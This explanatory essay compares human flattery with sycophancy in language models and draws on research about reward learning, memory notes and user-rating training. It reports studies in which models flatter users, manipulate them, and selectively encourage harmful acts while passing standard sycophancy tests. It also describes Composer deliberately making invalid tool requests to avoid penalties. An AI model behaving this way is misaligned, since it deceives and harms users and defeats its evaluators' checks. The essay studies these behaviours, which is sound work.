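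Du and colleagues also compare the circumstances in which people and models flatter. Human flattery usually takes place within a hierarchy, where everyone knows who has power over whom. A chatbot has no rank, and its role can change from assistant to confidant within one conversation. People can return flattery, but users have little reason to flatter a chatbot. Skilled human flatterers steer the conversation towards subjects that invite praise, whereas models mostly flatter after the user has expressed an opinion or feeling. Colleagues may witness an employee's flattery, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's.

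Most of these differences are matters of degree. Children flattered strangers who had no power over them, and waitresses compliment customers who do not compliment them back. Models can also take the initiative if training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a booking assistant on the ratings of simulated users, who disliked hearing that a booking had failed. After a failed booking, the assistant sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

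The difference in audience matters more, because bystanders notice flattery sooner than the person it is aimed at. An employee who praises a bad plan in a meeting risks her colleagues' ridicule, but when a chatbot flatters a user, nobody else is there to notice. The remaining differences are mostly in how people and models come to behave as they do.

### Learning after release

People keep learning from approval all their lives, but a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually stay fixed once its developer releases it. For the employee in the earlier example, the value of praising her manager had reached 0.89. After five meetings in which praise brought nothing, it would fall to 0.89 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.29. If a released model had stored the same value in its weights, it would stay at 0.89 for as long as the weights were fixed, however many times praise brought nothing.

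Persistence is poor evidence of a strong habit in a language model. If a person keeps flattering long after it has stopped winning approval, a weaker habit would probably have faded by then. When a model's weights are fixed, its tendency to flatter neither fades without reward nor grows stronger with practice. Devaluation tests are also harder to interpret. In a person, a gradual decline in flattery suggests reward learning, but in a released model it must come from something in the text the model is reading.

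That text can change a model's behaviour considerably. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students each asked a chatbot an average of 90 questions over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with or without a student's conversations or a short profile drawn from them. They counted how often the models found no fault with the person asking. Adding a profile raised this figure by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

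Reward cannot explain this increase in agreeableness, though it resembles the way a flatterer adapts as she gets to know her manager. All the students had talked to GPT 4.1 Mini, so Gemini and Claude were adapting to conversations they had never taken part in. Gemini also became 9% more agreeable, and Llama 4 Scout 15%, after artificial conversations that involved no real user. Part of the increase may come from having an earlier conversation to continue.

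The same study found a more selective response when two of the models explained political topics. Students rated the explanations as closer to their own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. People also need to know what a listener thinks before they can tailor a message, but for a model, having information about the user's views is enough to change its answer, even if no one has rewarded it for doing so.

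Memory systems, which store notes about a user for later conversations, can have a much larger effect. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, then asked models a question on the same subject. When given the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one on 5.7% of the moral questions. When a memory system called Mem0 replaced the conversation with one or two short notes, the model did so on 41.2%.

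The user had expressed the same belief in both cases, so a stronger wish to please is an unlikely explanation. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the notes, which tended to keep the user's belief but omit the assistant's objections to it. With Mem0, the rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the belief (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism, presumably because the notes recorded the change of mind. A colleague who had read only "he thinks this is acceptable" in a file might make the same mistake without wanting to flatter.

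Developers can also keep changing the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains Composer, the model in its programming tool, by turning users' responses into rewards. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, which makes Composer's learning nearly continuous. But an employee learns mostly from her own listeners, while Composer learns from all its users together, so one user's annoyance slightly changes the model that others use hours later.

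### Raters and users

In the 1965 experiment on agreement, the supervisor participants could please would also judge their work. A language model's listener and its judge are usually different. During training, approval comes from paid raters or from a reward model that predicts their judgements. After release, the model talks to users whose approval may have no effect on it.

Flattery of a user is therefore not evidence that the model has anything to gain from that user. Jones's prediction that people flatter more when they depend more on the listener also has no direct equivalent in language models. A prompt can describe the user as the model's manager, but that user has no more influence over the model's weights than any other user.

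A model can also know more about its users than about its raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so training can only teach it what raters like on average. Users reveal a great deal about themselves as they talk, so training on their ratings can teach a model to please different people in different ways.

Users may also be easier to flatter than raters. A user who rates an answer to her own question is the target of any flattery in it, while a rater who judges someone else's conversation is a bystander. If the findings on human flattery apply here, users' ratings should reward flattery more than raters' do.

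A failed update to ChatGPT is consistent with this. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

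The update was not a controlled experiment, since it also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. But the update does provide evidence that people approved, which most tests of sycophancy lack. The small group of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off.

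### Going without approval

Approval can matter more to people when they have been without it. *Social Reinforcer Effectiveness Under Isolation and Task Reversal Conditions* (Grimes, 1971) describes two experiments that Jacob Gewirtz and Donald Baer published in 1958. In the first, children aged four and five played a marble-sorting game with two possible responses, and an adult approved of whichever response the child had used less at first. Approval changed the children's choices more if they had just spent 20 minutes alone. In the second, approval had the most effect on children who had been alone and the least on those who had just received plenty of it while drawing and cutting things out.

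Gewirtz and Baer's results suggest that children can hunger for approval much as they do for food. But isolation might also have made them anxious or bored, and so more responsive to anything. *The Effect of Brief Social Deprivation on Social and Nonsocial Reinforcement* (Dorwart, Ezerman and colleagues, 1963) tested this with 49 first-grade boys, who had to learn which of two events was more likely. Only boys who had been deprived of company and then received social rewards learned to choose the more likely event at least as often as it occurred. Deprivation did not help boys who received nonsocial rewards, which counts against the explanation that isolation makes children more responsive in general.

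Another possibility is that the children were learning about the adult. *Effects of informational input on the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* proposes that children use the first part of such an experiment to judge how readily the adult gives praise, so "good" means more from someone who rarely says it. *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* describes an experiment that fits this idea. Forty third graders heard an adult say "good" either twice or 16 times in ten minutes. How often they had heard it affected their later learning when the same adult praised them, but not when a new adult did. If the children had needed approval as they need food, it probably would not have mattered which adult gave it. However, even the children who heard "good" only twice had an adult's company throughout, so the result does not rule out a need for approval after real isolation.

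An experiment with older participants found an effect that was only partly social. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 40 adolescents who twice spent nearly four hours alone, once with their phones and once without. After the session without phones, they decided more quickly whether to work for a reward. Those whose loneliness differed most between the two sessions also differed most in speed when the reward included pictures of people, but not when it included pictures of landscapes. Yet isolation also seemed to improve learning from non-social rewards, and the adolescents did not report a stronger craving for company as the hours passed.

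Nobody has shown that a language model can be short of approval in the way a person can. A chatbot without memory that receives no praise in a thousand conversations starts the next one exactly as it started the first. If it flatters more as a conversation goes on, we can't conclude that it has been short of approval, and we have no reason to expect that praising it first would satisfy a need for approval.

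Researchers cannot devalue approval for a language model by supplying plenty of it, as Gewirtz and Baer did with children. They can only change the model's input text, for instance by adding that the user's opinion does not matter. If the model then flatters less, its flattery may have depended on an expected gain, or it may only be imitating similar texts in which people flatter less.

The idea that children learn how readily an adult gives praise does have a plausible counterpart in models. If earlier messages in a conversation show that a user seldom gives praise, a model might treat a compliment from that user as better evidence that its last answer was good. Researchers could test this by varying the number of compliments and then introducing a different user. If the effect disappeared with the new user, it would resemble the result with the third graders, and explaining either finding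 would not require a hunger for praise.

### Imitation before reward

Language models learn from human writing before anyone rates their answers. That writing depicts flattering courtiers and anxious job applicants, and it includes advice on how to charm a manager. A model could therefore produce a well-timed compliment before being rewarded for one. People can also copy behaviour without being rewarded for it, as the players in the gambling task seemed to do.

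The form of a compliment is weak evidence of how a model came to produce it. An employee who praises her manager only in private has probably learned or figured out that this works. A model that does the same may be reproducing a pattern that people learned. According to Williams and colleagues, it is still somewhat unclear how much of models' sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the text they learned from.

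Comparing a model before and after training on ratings can show what that training added. Williams and colleagues began with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and most of its answers were harmless. After a few rounds of training on simulated users' ratings, it encouraged drug abuse and theft when users wanted encouragement. It also agreed with users' political opinions more often, though it had agreed with them a good deal before. The earlier agreement could have come from human writing or from the model's previous training, so this comparison cannot show where sycophancy begins.

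It does suggest how imitation and reward work together. The training method could only strengthen answers that the model happened to produce, so the model had to write something encouraging before a user could reward it. It had already learned many encouraging phrases from human writing. Children may learn manners in a similar way, first repeating a phrase they have heard and then keeping it because adults smile.

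### Private opinions and neutral prompts

Researchers try to compare a model's public and private opinions, as they do with people, by asking it the same question with and without the user's view. Bensal and colleagues, for example, count an answer as sycophantic if the model answered correctly without any context but chose the user's mistaken option when the context was added.

This is a sensible way to measure the effect of context, but an answer to a neutral prompt is still prompted, so it is only a stand-in for a private opinion. It is also not perfectly stable. When Bensal and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's answers to the science questions without any context, it abandoned 2.2% of its correct answers, apparently because its answers vary between runs. In 1.3% of cases, it moved to the option that the imaginary user would have preferred. With the full conversation, this figure was 1.1%,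 so the user's mistaken opinion had no detectable effect, although without the 1.3% baseline the result could easily have been mistaken for slight sycophancy.

The difference between two answers is harder to interpret when the question has no correct answer. Suppose a model tells a novelist that her manuscript is wonderful, but judges it harshly when the prompt does not mention an author. The harsh answer may reflect how reviews are usually written, just as warmth is the usual way to answer a nervous author, so it is not necessarily what the model "really" thinks. Batzner and colleagues warn that when a test describes the user to the model, it can confuse sycophancy with personalisation, which is often useful.

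Human opinions also depend on circumstances, so the contrast with people is not absolute. The students who slanted a description to suit a listener later came to believe their own slant. Some researchers have also found that a model's internal signals differ when it agrees with true claims and when it agrees with false ones. A model may therefore contain information that a claim is false while agreeing with it. This information is closer to a private opinion than a second answer is, although containing it is not the same as holding an opinion.

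### What still carries over

Despite these differences, the main lesson of the flattering employee still holds, that reward can fit behaviour to an audience without any plan. Williams and colleagues showed this with a chatbot that gave advice on personal problems. Most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a few preferred encouragement to do something harmful. Even when only 2% of users had this preference, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately.

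A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice and the susceptible 2% prefer encouragement, and each user gives 1 point to the kind of answer they prefer and 0 to the other. A model that always gives sound advice averages 0.98 points, and one that always encourages averages 0.02. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice averages 1.00. This is only 0.02 better on average than always giving sound advice, but in each conversation with a susceptible user the score rises from 0 to 1. If something distinguishes those conversations from the rest, training can strengthen encouragement in them without changing the model's other answers.

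Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy. Those tests were not designed to include the kind of user it had learned to encourage, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem. However, a language model simulated the users in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that the simulated users' ratings represent those of real users in general.

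When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and sometimes wrote of manipulating users for their own benefit. Although this reasoning describes a tactic if taken literally, the model had learned the behaviour without any written reasoning, so the reasons may have been added to a response that reward had already established. People may do something similar when they infer a goal from their own habits.

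Developers can also describe reward learning as if the model were planning. Composer sometimes needs to use tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally left any attempt with an invalid tool request out of the training data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a bad reward by deliberately making an invalid request on tasks it was likely to fail. The behavior doesn't require such insight, because proper attempts at difficult tasks often led to a penalty and invalid requests never did, so training would make invalid requests relatively more common.

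Composer later began to ask more clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. A user who saw only the questions might have thought it was careful. An employee who keeps asking for more details before she commits herself may be careful, or she may have learned that nobody blames her for work she has not started.

What will help depends on the cause. In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, storing the assistant's replies along with the user's beliefs made models less likely to adopt the user's mistakes. Storing the replies would probably have done little for the GPT-4o update if the model was trained on ratings that favored agreement.
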